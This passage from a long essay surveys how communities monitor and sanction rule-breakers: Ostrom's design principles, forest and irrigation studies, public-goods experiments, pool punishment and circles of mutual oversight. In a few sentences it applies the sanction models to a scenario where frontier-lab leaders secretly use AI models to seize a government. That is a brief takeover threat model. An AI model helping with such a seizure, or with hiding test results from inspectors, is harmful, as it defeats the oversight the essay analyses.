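Monitoring and conditional commitment support each other. Users who monitor find that others comply, so they keep complying themselves. Because their compliance depends on that of others, they also keep monitoring. But if users find more breaches than they expected, some will follow the rules less strictly, and users will find even more breaches the next time they check.

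Ostrom disagreed with the many theoretical models that assumed a few breaches would start such a collapse. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village knew that nearly everyone else was taking wood illegally. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass. The thieves took only what they desperately needed, and the forest survived. But the case also shows that neighbours who know each other well enough to monitor each other easily can agree to ignore breaches.

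Ostrom inferred these motives from the way the institutions worked, since the account books of medieval Spain do not record why farmers obeyed. In 2010 the economists Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld published a more direct test, using 49 groups that managed forests in the Bale region of Ethiopia. They had 679 members play a game for real money with an anonymous partner. Each player stated how much they would contribute to a common pot for each amount the partner might contribute. Those who gave more when the partner gave more counted as conditional cooperators.

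Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, measured by the number of young trees. Conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol than members who gave nothing in the game. These results fit Ostrom's account closely, since the people whose cooperation depended on others did more of the checking. They do not show what caused what. Conditional cooperators may improve a group's management, but living in a well-run group may also teach people to become conditional cooperators.

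### Eight design principles

The long-lasting systems had such different rules that no particular rule could explain why they survived. Ostrom looked for features they shared and listed eight "design principles". She called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. Each principle can help monitoring.

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends, so a watcher can recognise an intruder.
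2. Rules that fit local conditions: limits on use suit the place and match what each user contributes, so fewer people feel justified in cheating.
3. Collective choice: most users can help change the rules, so they can replace rules that are too hard to check.
4. Monitoring: those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them, so they have reasons to do it honestly.
5. Graduated sanctions: first penalties are small, so people can report a neighbour's lapse without ruining him.
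6. Cheap ways to settle conflicts: users and officials can quickly get a local hearing, which exposes false accusations and settles what a rule means.
7. Recognition of the right to organise: outside governments let users make their own rules, so an offender cannot easily get the monitors overruled.
8. Nested organisation: in larger systems, small groups watch their own members while wider bodies handle problems between groups.

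Ostrom derived the list from the long-lasting cases, so they were bound to fit it. Her comparison with failed cases was more informative. None of the failed cases had more than three of the eight features, and most had no effective monitoring. The fishery at Mawelle in Sri Lanka was an exception. It had monitoring and rules suited to the place, but no effective limit on how many people could join, and newcomers kept arriving until there was little profit left for anyone. Monitoring can get people to follow rules, but it could not prevent this overcrowding because the rules allowed it.

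### Evidence from many communities

Ostrom chose her main cases because they had lasted, which weakens any claim that monitoring made them last. If many communities watched each other just as carefully and still ruined their forests, a study of survivors would miss them.

Later studies covered more ordinary groups. In 2005, Clark Gibson, John Williams and Elinor Ostrom reported on 178 groups of forest users. Groups that regularly monitored their members and enforced their rules tended to have forests in better condition, whether or not they were formally organised, depended heavily on the forest or had high trust and cooperation among their members. This makes it less likely that monitoring was merely a sign of one of those other advantages.

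Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) ran a broader test in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They rated how far each of 91 studies published after Ostrom's book supported her principles, from 1 for strong opposition to 5 for strong support. The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies were much more critical than the ones with field data.

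From the detailed case studies, they also extracted 77 cases of communities managing a resource. They recorded whether each had succeeded and which of the principles it satisfied. These are the counts for monitoring:

| Feature | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

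The monitors' accountability to the users was therefore a better sign of success than their presence. In one forest in Nepal, for example, each household helped pay the guards and the users supervised them. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and people were beginning to take too much wood.

These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of monitoring. Cox and colleagues relied on what the original researchers reported and excluded cases with missing or unclear information, which left only 38 of the 77 cases for the second row of the table. Researchers may also look harder for rules that could explain a thriving forest, and may describe monitoring there that they would not have mentioned in a ruined one.

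The correlation also does not show whether the monitoring or the forest's condition came first. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble. The opposite bias is also possible, since a community with a productive forest can better afford to pay guards.

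Close community ties might also produce both monitoring and success. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups were communities whose members were vulnerable to one another. People who expect to live side by side for life, and whose children will inherit the same fields, have many reasons to behave well. They may set up good monitoring because they already cooperate. Ostrom noted that the populations in her long-lasting cases were stable and that a reputation for honesty was valuable there. If Singleton and Taylor are right, groups that copy the monitoring but lack such a community would achieve less than the case studies suggest.

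### Randomised trials of monitoring

An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly choosing which communities start to monitor. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reported coordinated trials in six countries, which compared 400 communities assigned to a monitoring programme with 347 others. Because assignment was random, richer forests or more trusting villagers should have been about equally common in both groups.

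| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with programme | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
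| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

According to Purohit's brief of the same title, outside organisations, usually charities, introduced the programme at community workshops everywhere except China. They helped select monitors, trained them and paid them to report on the resource monthly or quarterly. Residents then received the findings through leaflets, posters or meetings. After at least a year, the researchers surveyed residents and measured physical outcomes such as forest loss, water pollutants and the electricity used by wells.

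In five of the six countries, at least 80 percent of the communities in the programme monitored every quarter. Across the six trials, the programme reduced damage to the resource or use of it, and increased residents' knowledge and satisfaction. Slough and colleagues call these effects modest. The effects were largest where overuse had been most severe. The programme had no consistent effect on residents' sense of responsibility for the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

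Brazil was the exception on participation, as few of its 80 communities took up monitoring and activity declined during the year. The organisations running the programme had a weaker presence there, and some of the measuring devices could not be used in every village. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that villages were less likely to take part when their leaders or residents had difficulty coordinating. Groundwater is also hard to observe, because a farmer cannot see a neighbour's pump lowering the water table the way a farmer in Valencia can see an open gate.

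The trials partly answer the main objection to the case studies by showing that monitoring can improve resource management in communities that had not chosen it. Its association with success is therefore not due entirely to selection. But the effects were modest, and they give no reason to think that monitoring accounts for most of the gap between success and failure in the table based on Cox and his colleagues' counts. The trials may, however, understate what monitoring can do, because they compared communities by assignment and so included villages that were assigned to monitor but did little of it.

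The trials also tested something narrower than the arrangements in Valencia and Törbel. Outsiders started the programme and paid the monitors, so the results do not show that users would do the work unpaid. In Peru the main threat came from other outsiders, whom the residents watched without being watched in return. A trial lasting about a year cannot show whether monitoring survives a long drought, a change of leadership or the end of outside funding.

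The programme tested in all six trials also added no new penalties. Monitors reported on the state of the forest or the water, and each community had to deal with offenders by whatever means it already had. In Valencia, by contrast, a farmer who saw his neighbour wasting water could take him to court that Thursday.

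## Graduated sanctions and the cost of punishing

Castellón's irrigators risked a fine of a few pennies for stealing water that could save a crop. Elinor Ostrom found equally light first penalties in many other lasting commons. They puzzled her because she had spent fifteen years studying police departments, and economists who write about crime argue that a penalty must be large enough to make a breach not worth the risk, even for someone who will probably escape. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* (Ostrom, 2009), she recalls that the first penalty was often too low to affect whether cheating was profitable.

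### Why the first penalty is small

Elinor Ostrom came to regard the first penalty mainly as information. A farmer who takes water out of turn may have misread the schedule or be in difficulty. A small fine shows him that his neighbours noticed, so he will expect them to notice again. It also shows that they still trust him and want only a token of regret. The rest of the community hears about the fine too, which reassures those who keep the rules only as long as others do.

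During fieldwork in the hills of Nepal in the 1990s, Ostrom saw a cow in a fenced field in the middle of a village. Her colleagues explained that it was in a kind of jail. The farmers who ran the local irrigation system first gave a spoken warning to anyone who broke the rules on water or maintenance. If he kept breaking them, three adult members could agree to fetch one of his cows. Everyone in the village knew whose cow it was, and the village council gave away its milk until the owner paid a modest fee. In a Guatemalan forest community that Ostrom also describes, offenders first had to do extra work, for example in the tree nursery. More serious breaches cost them some of their access to firewood, and for the worst, someone might ring the church bell to call a special meeting.

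Heavy first penalties would also drive out people whom the community needs. Suppose a farmer irrigates 25 times a year, takes too much by mistake on one turn in a hundred, and has neighbours who catch four mistakes in five. If a first offence led to expulsion, about 18 percent of honest farmers would be expelled within a year. If expulsion came only after a second offence, the figure would be under 2 percent. An expelled farmer no longer helps to clear the canal or pay the guards, and he has little left to lose by stealing water at night.

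Game theorists have often explained cooperation with a "grim trigger", a strategy of cooperating until somebody cheats once and then never cooperating again. Ostrom reports in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), that her team's review of fisheries and irrigation systems found no cases of it.

### When a small fine deters

A small fine can still deter if the gain from cheating is small as well. Let *g* be what an offender gains from a breach, *d* the chance that someone detects it and *F* the penalty. A person who cares only about money will keep the rule if

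*d* × *F* > *g*.

In an ordinary week, a farmer who runs a few minutes over his turn gains perhaps $1 worth of water. If the next farmer in line catches him four times in five, a $2 fine costs him $1.60 on average, which is more than he gains by overrunning.

In a drought the same water may be worth 20 dollars to a farmer. If four in five thefts are detected, only a fine above 25 dollars would deter him, so a 2-dollar fine is little more than a fee. But suppose that a second offence costs him his water for the rest of the season, a loss of 400 dollars. A purely selfish farmer would steal until he was first fined, which would take 1.25 thefts on average, worth 25 dollars. After that, another theft would carry an expected penalty of 320 dollars for a gain of 20, so he would stop. The rising scale therefore limits his thefts to a loss the village can bear, though it does not prevent the first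 one.

A cheap first breach is tolerable only if the others can still punish the next one. Suppose the leaders of a frontier lab secretly used its models to take control of a government. The courts and police who would have to punish them might by then be under their command. If *r* is the chance that anyone can still impose the penalty after detecting the breach, the condition becomes

*d* × *r* × *F* > *g*.

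With *d* at 80 percent and *r* at 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 12.5 times the gain, and when the gain is control of a country, nobody has that much to forfeit. If *r* is zero, no penalty is large enough. Repetition does not help either, because the others would have no later chance to withdraw their cooperation. Small, rising penalties could work against earlier and lesser breaches, such as hiding a test result or turning away an inspector, while the lab still depends on other people.

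### Evidence on penalties that rise

Using a mathematical model, Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee found in 2013 that graduated punishment is efficient when people differ in how strongly they respond to incentives. Intuitively, a uniform fine large enough to deter the most stubborn users is far more than the others need and also falls on honest mistakes, while a fine that suits the majority leaves the stubborn few undeterred. A rising scale lets a community reserve heavy penalties for the worst breaches.

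In the field, the effect of graduated sanctions is hard to separate from the effects of a well-run commons' other practices. Ostrom cites a comparison of two forests in Nepal by Ambika Gautam and Ganesh Shivakoti. The Jyalachitti forest was regrowing while the Dhulikhel forest was getting worse, and the two differed in their use of graduated sanctions. But the Jyalachitti users also made their own rules and had better ways of settling disputes, so the comparison cannot show how much the sanctions contributed.

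Experiments can vary such features one at a time. Fijnanda van Klingeren and Vincent Buskens designed a laboratory game to study graduated sanctions and another of Ostrom's principles, that users should choose their own rules. But a laboratory session lasts only an hour or two, and much of the argument for starting with light penalties concerns keeping people in an arrangement for decades.

### Covenants with and without a sword

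Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested that claim with students at Indiana University. The researchers wanted to know whether people who share a resource can keep promises to each other without an outside enforcer, and whether they would pay to punish those who broke their promises.

Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, sets out the game. In each round, eight players divided their tokens between two markets. A safe market paid 5 cents per token. The other stood for a shared resource such as a fishery. If the group put *X* tokens into it, the total return was

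23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents,

which the players shared in proportion to what each had put in. With 36 tokens in the shared market, each token earned 14 cents. With 64 tokens each earned 7 cents, and with 72 only 5, no better than the safe market.

The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the shared market, an average of 4.5 per player. But at that point a player who added one more token gained about 7.6 cents, while the other seven together lost about 7.9 cents. Selfish players would keep adding tokens until each had put in 8, or 64 in total. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on alone. The group then earns 40 percent of the largest possible surplus over what the safe market would have paid.

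The table shows what share of that surplus groups achieved when each player had 25 tokens a round. Players had to pay a fee to fine each other, so the last column deducts both fees and fines.

| Treatment | Share of best surplus | After fees and fines |
|---|---:|---:|
| No talk and no fines | −3% | no fines |
| Talk before every round | 62% | no fines |
| Imposed fines without talk | 39% | gain wiped out |
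| One discussion, then imposed fines | 85% | 69% |
| Talk, and the group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| Talk, and the group decided against fines | 56% | no fines |

Players who could not talk did slightly worse than if they had stayed out of the shared market. Letting players talk before every round raised their surplus to 62 percent of the maximum, although they saw only the group's total and so could not tell who had cheated. They scolded the unidentified cheater as a "scumbucket", which was often enough to bring that player back to the agreed amount. Players took more than they had promised in 13 percent of decisions.

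In the treatment with imposed fines, the experimenters published what each player had put in. Anyone could then pay between 5 and 20 cents, depending on the session, to take between 10 and 80 cents from another player. Because of the second-order problem, a selfish player would never pay, but the students often did, especially when the fee was low and the fine was large by comparison. Most fines fell on the heaviest users. A few players who had been fined struck back at whoever had taken least, guessing that those players had fined them. The punishment used up what the group had gained. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) concluded that people even tend to overuse costly sanctions.

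For the treatment that let groups choose their own fines, the researchers called back players who had already played the game. Each group met to decide how many tokens to invest, whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups adopted fines, ranging from 10 cents to 1 dollar. These groups broke their agreements in only 4 percent of decisions, so they seldom had to pay for punishment. The two groups that decided against fines broke their agreements in 42 percent of decisions.

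The results count against Hobbes's claim, since talk alone took groups from nothing to well over half of the possible surplus. Fines without an agreement achieved little. The evidence that fines work best when groups choose them is weaker, because it comes from only six groups, and those that agreed to use fines may already have been better at reaching agreement.

The laboratory also provided some of the enforcement. When players could fine each other, the computer showed them everyone's choices for free, and nobody could refuse to pay a fine. Outside the laboratory, a fishing crew can hide its catch, and a rich offender can fight the penalty in court or ignore it.

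In a field experiment in Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis tested the effect of an outside rule by having villagers play a similar game about gathering wood. They told some groups that a new regulation limited each person's time in the forest, and gave each player a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round. At that rate, a penalty deters a selfish player only if it is more than 16 times the gain from breaking the rule. Ostrom reports that these villagers took more wood than others who had no regulation but could talk to each other. The researchers concluded that weak enforcement of the outside rule had crowded out the villagers' concern for the group.

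### Who will pay to punish

The Indiana players met the same people round after round, so a player who fined someone might benefit later from that person's better behaviour. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter removed that motive in an experiment published in 2002. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token a student paid into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor lost 0.6 overall. Students then saw what the others had paid in and could spend one token to take three from any of them.

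In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the groups changed every round and nobody met the same person twice, so any improvement in an offender's behaviour benefited strangers. Still, 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once. Contributions rose over time when students could punish and fell when they could not. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. Anger therefore solves part of the second-order problem, at least when punishing costs a token and the target cannot retaliate.

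Early rounds can make punishment look more wasteful than it is, because players pay to fine others before the threat of fines has much effect. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of ten and fifty rounds. In the fifty-round game, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not. The Indiana result, in which fines wiped out the gains, might have looked better in a longer experiment.

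People also punish those who contribute generously. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports experiments of this kind with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only those who gave little, while in others they punished generous contributors just as much. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the places where students quickly learned to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, many paid to punish people more generous than themselves, even though they benefited from that generosity.

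Begley reported in *Human Nature the World Over Not So Fast* that the most cooperative participants contributed 90 percent of their chips on average and the least cooperative 29 percent. In some places, players punished cooperators often enough to cancel the benefit of punishment. Begley calls this revenge, which is probably part of the explanation, but the players did not know who had punished them and could only guess whom to punish in return.

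Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished cooperators more in countries with a weak rule of law and weak civic norms, such as those against tax evasion. Sixteen groups are too few to establish causation. But the pattern suggests that mutual punishment is most useful where courts and civic norms are already strong, which makes it less likely that it can replace working courts.

In Nikos Nikiforakis's (2008) version of the public goods game, players could pay to punish whoever had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than in a game with no punishment. This may be another reason for communities to start with small penalties, since they give people less reason to retaliate.

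One remedy is to pay the punisher. Villages in the Italian Alps used to give part of a fine to whoever reported the offender, much as Castellón did. Marco Casari and Charles Plott turned this rule into a laboratory game where a player could pay to inspect another and keep the fine for any overuse. Groups reached 94 percent of the best possible return in the version with heavy fines, compared with 28 percent in a game without inspections that had somewhat different payoffs.

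The reward led players to inspect nearly every decision, but the inspection fees brought the net return down to 77 percent. Ostrom notes that the players who used the resource least were the most eager to inspect. Casari and Plott thought that some of them were spiteful, and that paying for useful reports was a good way for the villages to channel spite.

### A jointly funded enforcer

A group can also assign punishment to a shared institution, as Valencia's farmers do with their water court. Researchers call this pool punishment because members pay into a common fund that covers the cost of punishing offenders. In peer punishment, each member decides whether to punish and bears the cost alone.

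Karl Sigmund, Hannelore De Silva, Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert used a 2010 model, in which people copy strategies that earn more, to compare peer punishment with punishment paid for from a common fund. Once peer punishment has stopped all cheating, people who would never punish look and earn the same as those who would. Non-punishers can then become more common without anyone noticing, and there may be nobody left to act when a cheat appears. With a fund, members pay before the joint work begins, so those who do not pay are visible even if nobody cheats, and the group can penalise them too.

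The disadvantage of pool punishment is that members must pay into the fund even when nobody breaks the rules. Suppose ten fishing crews hire a warden for 1,000 dollars a season, or 100 dollars each. If they punished each other instead, at a cost of 50 dollars per breach, five breaches would cost 250 dollars and a season without any would cost nothing. In the model, peer punishment did better if the fund could not penalise people who failed to pay. If it could, pool punishment did better, and the group gave up some efficiency for stability.

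In a 2012 experiment by Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, participants faced a similar choice between the two kinds of punishment. Most chose the pool when it also punished cooperators who did not pay for punishment, even though it cost money when nobody was cheating. The participants then kept each other paying, because anyone who stopped was punished.

In both studies, the enforcer is a rule that fines exactly the people it should, cannot be bribed, and cannot spend the money on anything else. A real warden can take bribes, misspend the money, ignore a friend's nets, or fine a crew that complained about him, and the crews have given him the money and authority to do so. The compulsory payments that make the fund stable also make it harder to cut off a bad warden's funding.

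Fishing crews can hold a hired warden accountable because they can see whether he patrols, and ten crews can dismiss one man. But an enforcer strong enough to restrain the leaders of a frontier lab would bring back the regress of oversight, since someone would have to oversee the enforcer. If the people who paid for it had also given up their own means of punishing, they would have no means of restraining it.

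## Whether a circle of watchers can end the regress

An enforcer is less dangerous if the bodies it polices also police it. When three bodies each check a different one of the others, each has an overseer and none stands above the rest, so the chain of overseers forms a circle instead of going on for ever.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) described a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He concluded that the circle works if watching makes the guards honest. But guard 1 might prefer to sleep, or to share the treasure with the other two.

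Hurwicz also gave a more practical example, in which the police and their supervisors are both corrupt but the supervisors hold elected office. Voters can remove the supervisors, who therefore have a reason to make the police do their jobs. The police guard the voters, who in turn guard the supervisors. Corrupt policing harms voters directly, which gives them a motive to keep watch that the three guards may lack.

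### When watching the watchers pays

Suppose three ports, A, B and C, have agreed to inspect imported food. To check that they do, A audits B, B audits C and C audits A. Each audit also covers whether the other port has carried out its own audit. An audit costs $10,000 a round. The ports share records and accept each other's certificates, which is worth $17,000 a round to each of them, so a port that pays for its audit has a net gain of $7,000.

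A port that skips its audit saves $10,000. Suppose the port that audits it notices four times in five, and the other two ports then refuse to deal with it for three rounds. The offender loses $7,000 in each of those rounds. Later losses count for less, by a discount factor δ per round. If δ is 0.9, a dollar lost next round is worth 90 cents now, one lost in the second round 81 cents, and one lost in the third about 73 cents. Three rounds of exclusion cost about $17,070 in present terms. With a four in five chance of detection, the expected loss is about $13,660, which is more than the $10,000 saved, so the port does the audit.

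In general, let *c* be the cost of monitoring, *d* the chance that someone detects a shirker, *v* what the shirker loses in each round of exclusion and *T* the number of rounds. Monitoring is self-enforcing if

*c* < *d* × *v* × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

Two rounds of exclusion would not be enough in this example, since the expected loss would be only about $9,580. Less patient ports must face longer exclusion. If δ is 0.7, it has to last five rounds, and if δ is below about 0.64, even permanent exclusion will not make a port do its audits.

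The regress could return because somebody has to carry out the exclusion. Suppose B has skipped an audit, and shunning B costs A and C $1,000 each per round. C might secretly keep dealing with B. The ports can treat that as an offence with the same penalty, so that A readmits B and both of them shun C for three rounds. If C again faces a four in five chance of discovery, its expected loss is about $12,300, compared with a saving of $1,000. The same rule covers a port that fails to punish C, and every later failure to punish, so three ports can deal with an endless series of possible offences using one penalty.

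### How the circle fails

The same three ports can also settle into never auditing anyone. If each expects the others to skip their audits and to ignore skipped audits, a port that audits anyway spends $10,000 and changes nothing. This is also an equilibrium, and the ports prefer it because each keeps the full $17,000, but it harms the people who eat the food. A circle is therefore more dependable when the watchers themselves suffer from what they fail to catch, as Valencia's farmers did when a neighbour took too much water.

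The circle can also fail if two members join against the third. Suppose A and B seize harbour fees worth $12,000 a round from C and split them equally. Each is supposed to punish the other, but neither will. C can refuse to deal with them, but that costs each of them only $1,000 of the $6,000 it gains each round. C might win B over by offering it a larger share of A's fees, but A would then be the victim.

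Making C's refusal more costly does not solve the problem. To deter A and B, losing C's cooperation would have to cost each of them more than $6,000 a round. But shunning an ordinary offender would then cost each punisher the same amount, which is most of the $7,000 it gains from the arrangement. With these numbers, the ports would rather leave the offence unpunished. A larger circle protects better against small pacts, because two conspirators among seven face five opponents, but four conspirators would still outnumber the rest.

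### Citizens who must react together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) analysed a similar problem between a ruler and citizens. He argued that officials respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest. It is in their interest if citizens will act together against a breach, but citizens find this difficult when the breach harms some of them and benefits others.

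Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to Weingast's game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. A ruler faces two citizens, A and B. If the ruler robs one of them, the victim loses 6 and the ruler gains 3, because half of what the ruler takes is destroyed. The robbery fails only if both citizens resist, and each citizen who resists loses 1 whether or not the robbery fails. Robbing both gives them a shared reason to resist, so it is safer for the ruler to rob A and pay B 1 out of the proceeds. B would then lose 2 by resisting, 1 from the act of resisting and 1 in forgone payment. A expects B not to resist, so A does not resist either.

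Repetition can change B's decision. Suppose each citizen will defend the other only as long as the other has always done the same, and that once either of them fails, the ruler robs both in every later round. B can give up 2 now or lose 6 in each future round. B will resist if

2 < 6δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be above one quarter. Citizens who care even moderately about the future can thus restrain a ruler without anyone above the ruler to help them. But the game has another equilibrium, in which the ruler robs A in every round and B always goes along with it.

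Weingast stressed that citizens also have to agree on what counts as a breach. If A regards a new tax as theft and B thinks it lawful, the ruler can collect it safely. A constitution can help by naming the breaches in advance. Weingast's main historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the crown attacked one party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. When James II threatened the Tories as well, both parties turned against him, and he lost the throne in 1688. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things a monarch must not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. In Weingast's account, both parties knew from this list when to resist the next king.

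In *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, Weingast (2005) observed that constitutions often come out of crises, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain a ruler in time. The Tories agreed to general limits after the king had turned on them too, but they could still remove him.

Cason and Mui tested the game with students at two universities. When a leader robbed both followers, they resisted together 69 percent of the time, and leaders soon learned not to do it. After the first ten rounds, in more than 95 percent of robberies the leader robbed one follower and paid the other to go along. When the same three people played together repeatedly but the followers could not communicate, leaders still divided them in this way at least half the time.

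Repetition also helps the leader, who can punish an accomplice for changing sides. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader robbed somebody in most rounds. In 22 of these games the accomplice resisted in the first round, and in 18 of those the leader made that player the next victim. When the experimenters shuffled the followers' labels so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, accomplices resisted more often. Private messages between the followers reduced robbery substantially, although promises were not binding. In a later experiment with some bearing on circles of organisations, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), Cason and Mui had groups make each player's decisions and found the same rates of robbery and resistance as with individuals.

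### A public body that only classifies

A written list of breaches cannot settle every case, and people who accept the same words may apply them differently. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) studies how a public body could settle such disagreements without the power to punish.

Their model has one seller and two buyers. Suppose the seller charges each buyer $100 a round for goods that cost $55 to supply, and δ is again 0.9. The seller saves $55 by sending one buyer worthless goods. If only that buyer stays away in the next round, the seller loses a profit of $45, worth $40.50 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the lost profit is worth $81 today, so cheating does not pay.

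The buyers may disagree about whether a late delivery counts as cheating, and neither can predict how the other will judge it. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that classifies each delivery as wrongful or not. It could be a court, a merchants' guild or village elders. Its rulings let each buyer know when the other is likely to join a boycott, and let the seller know what will provoke one.

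A buyer who boycotts loses a round of trade, so B needs a reason to join a boycott over a wrong done to A. In the ports example, the reason is that members punish those who fail to punish. Hadfield and Weingast rejected that answer, partly because they found it hard to explain why anyone would start following such a rule. In their model, B joins to show that it still finds the rulings worth defending. If B stayed out, A would conclude that B had given up on the arrangement, and A would stop boycotting too. The seller could then cheat them both, so B protects its own future deliveries by defending A.

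B will do this only if the rulings protect B often enough and are likely to stay the same. A body that always sided with A would lose B's support, and its rulings would then have no effect on the seller. This gives the buyers some control over the body that judges for them. But the protection extends only to buyers whose help is necessary. If two boycotters are enough to deter the seller, the rulings can ignore a third buyer, such as the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's example who buys from the same seller as two members of the elite. They also assumed that buyers make no false complaints, which a buyer might use to extort money from an honest seller.

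### The law merchant

Medieval trade once seemed to provide a historical example of such a body. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from much of Europe met at fairs in Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. A merchant could promise good cloth, deliver bad cloth and go home, where the judges at the fair could not reach him. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) proposed that merchants came to trust each other because judges, some of them merchants, applied a commercial code known as the law merchant, and traders obeyed out of fear for their reputations.

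In their model, traders change partners every round, so a victim may never meet the cheat again. Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 to each trader, a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 2, and the victim loses 1. If everyone knows what everyone else has done, the cheat's next partner can cheat him in return, and a trader who fails to do so can be cheated in turn. This is the circle of ports with many more members, and it keeps traders honest if δ is at least one half. If traders know nothing about their partners' pasts, everyone always cheats, however much they care about the future.

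A judge can supply the missing information cheaply. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other owes damages from an earlier case. Only traders who have asked may later sue, so people have a private reason to pay for checks that also protect strangers. The judge cannot force a cheat to pay damages, but other traders will refuse to deal with the cheat until he does. In one example from Milgrom and colleagues, traders still behave honestly if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9, even though cheating is seven times as profitable as an honest deal, the judge's fee takes a third of the honest profit, and a lawsuit costs three times that profit.

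The judge could threaten to invent a debt unless a merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues found an equilibrium in which merchants expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand forever. Merchants therefore refuse to pay and stay away from the judge, who gains nothing by the threat and loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real unpaid debt, and left that case unsolved. Here too, two members join against a third, since the judge and the cheat both profit while the cheat's next partner loses.

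Many historians doubt that the fairs worked in this way. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reviewed the evidence on medieval trade and concluded that it does not support the view that private institutions successfully replaced public authority, at the Champagne fairs or elsewhere. In a 2012 article on the fairs, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie pointed to the courts and officials of the counts of Champagne, who could compel merchants to appear and could seize their goods. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the legal historian Emily Kadens calls the whole story a myth and argues that merchants had little need of a special law, partly because local governments protected their rights.

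Milgrom and colleagues had noted that the fairs controlled who could enter and locked up merchants caught cheating. They offered the model as a simplification and acknowledged that it did not explain how news of a merchant's dishonesty travelled between trading centres. The model still shows how a court without police could restrain traders, but the fairs are poor evidence that one did. The fairs look more like the groundwater basins of California, where the parties settled much among themselves because public courts backed the settlement.

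### Genoa's hired outsider

Merchants at a fair could shun a cheat without having to fight him. The economic historian Avner Greif studied twelfth-century Genoa, where rival clans with soldiers competed to control the city. Their conflict led to civil war in the 1160s and again from 1189. In 1194 the Genoese began hiring an outsider, called a podestà, to govern the city, usually for a year. The podestà brought his own judges and about twenty soldiers.

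Greif gave his fullest account of the podestà in *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006). He argued that the podestà kept the peace by being ready to join whichever clan was attacked. Suppose one clan can raise 110 fighters, its rival 100 and the podestà 20. The stronger clan might attack and win if the podestà stayed out, but it would face 120 fighters if he joined its rival. The podestà could not seize Genoa for himself, because either clan could defeat him.

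The podestà could still have joined the stronger clan and helped it destroy the weaker one. Greif attributes his restraint to his weakness. The city paid him well if he finished his term with the peace intact. A clan might promise him more for his help, but once it controlled Genoa it would have no further use for him, and with twenty soldiers he could not make it pay. A podestà with an army large enough to collect such a bribe would also have been a danger to the city. Other rules kept him from forming attachments by barring him from marrying a Genoese or doing business in the city. Officials also examined his conduct before he left.

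Greif credits this system with a long period of relative peace and growth, but trade was growing in other Italian cities too, so it is uncertain how much the podestà contributed. The clans also kept their fortified houses and armed followers, and they resumed fighting each other in the thirteenth century. In 1339 the Genoese chose a doge to rule for life. The office of podestà also did not restrain everyone who held it. Ezzelino da Romano served as podestà of Verona in the 1220s and later ruled the city as a tyrant.

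### What a circle needs

Mutual watching can sustain itself only under certain conditions, and even then the members may settle into watching nobody.

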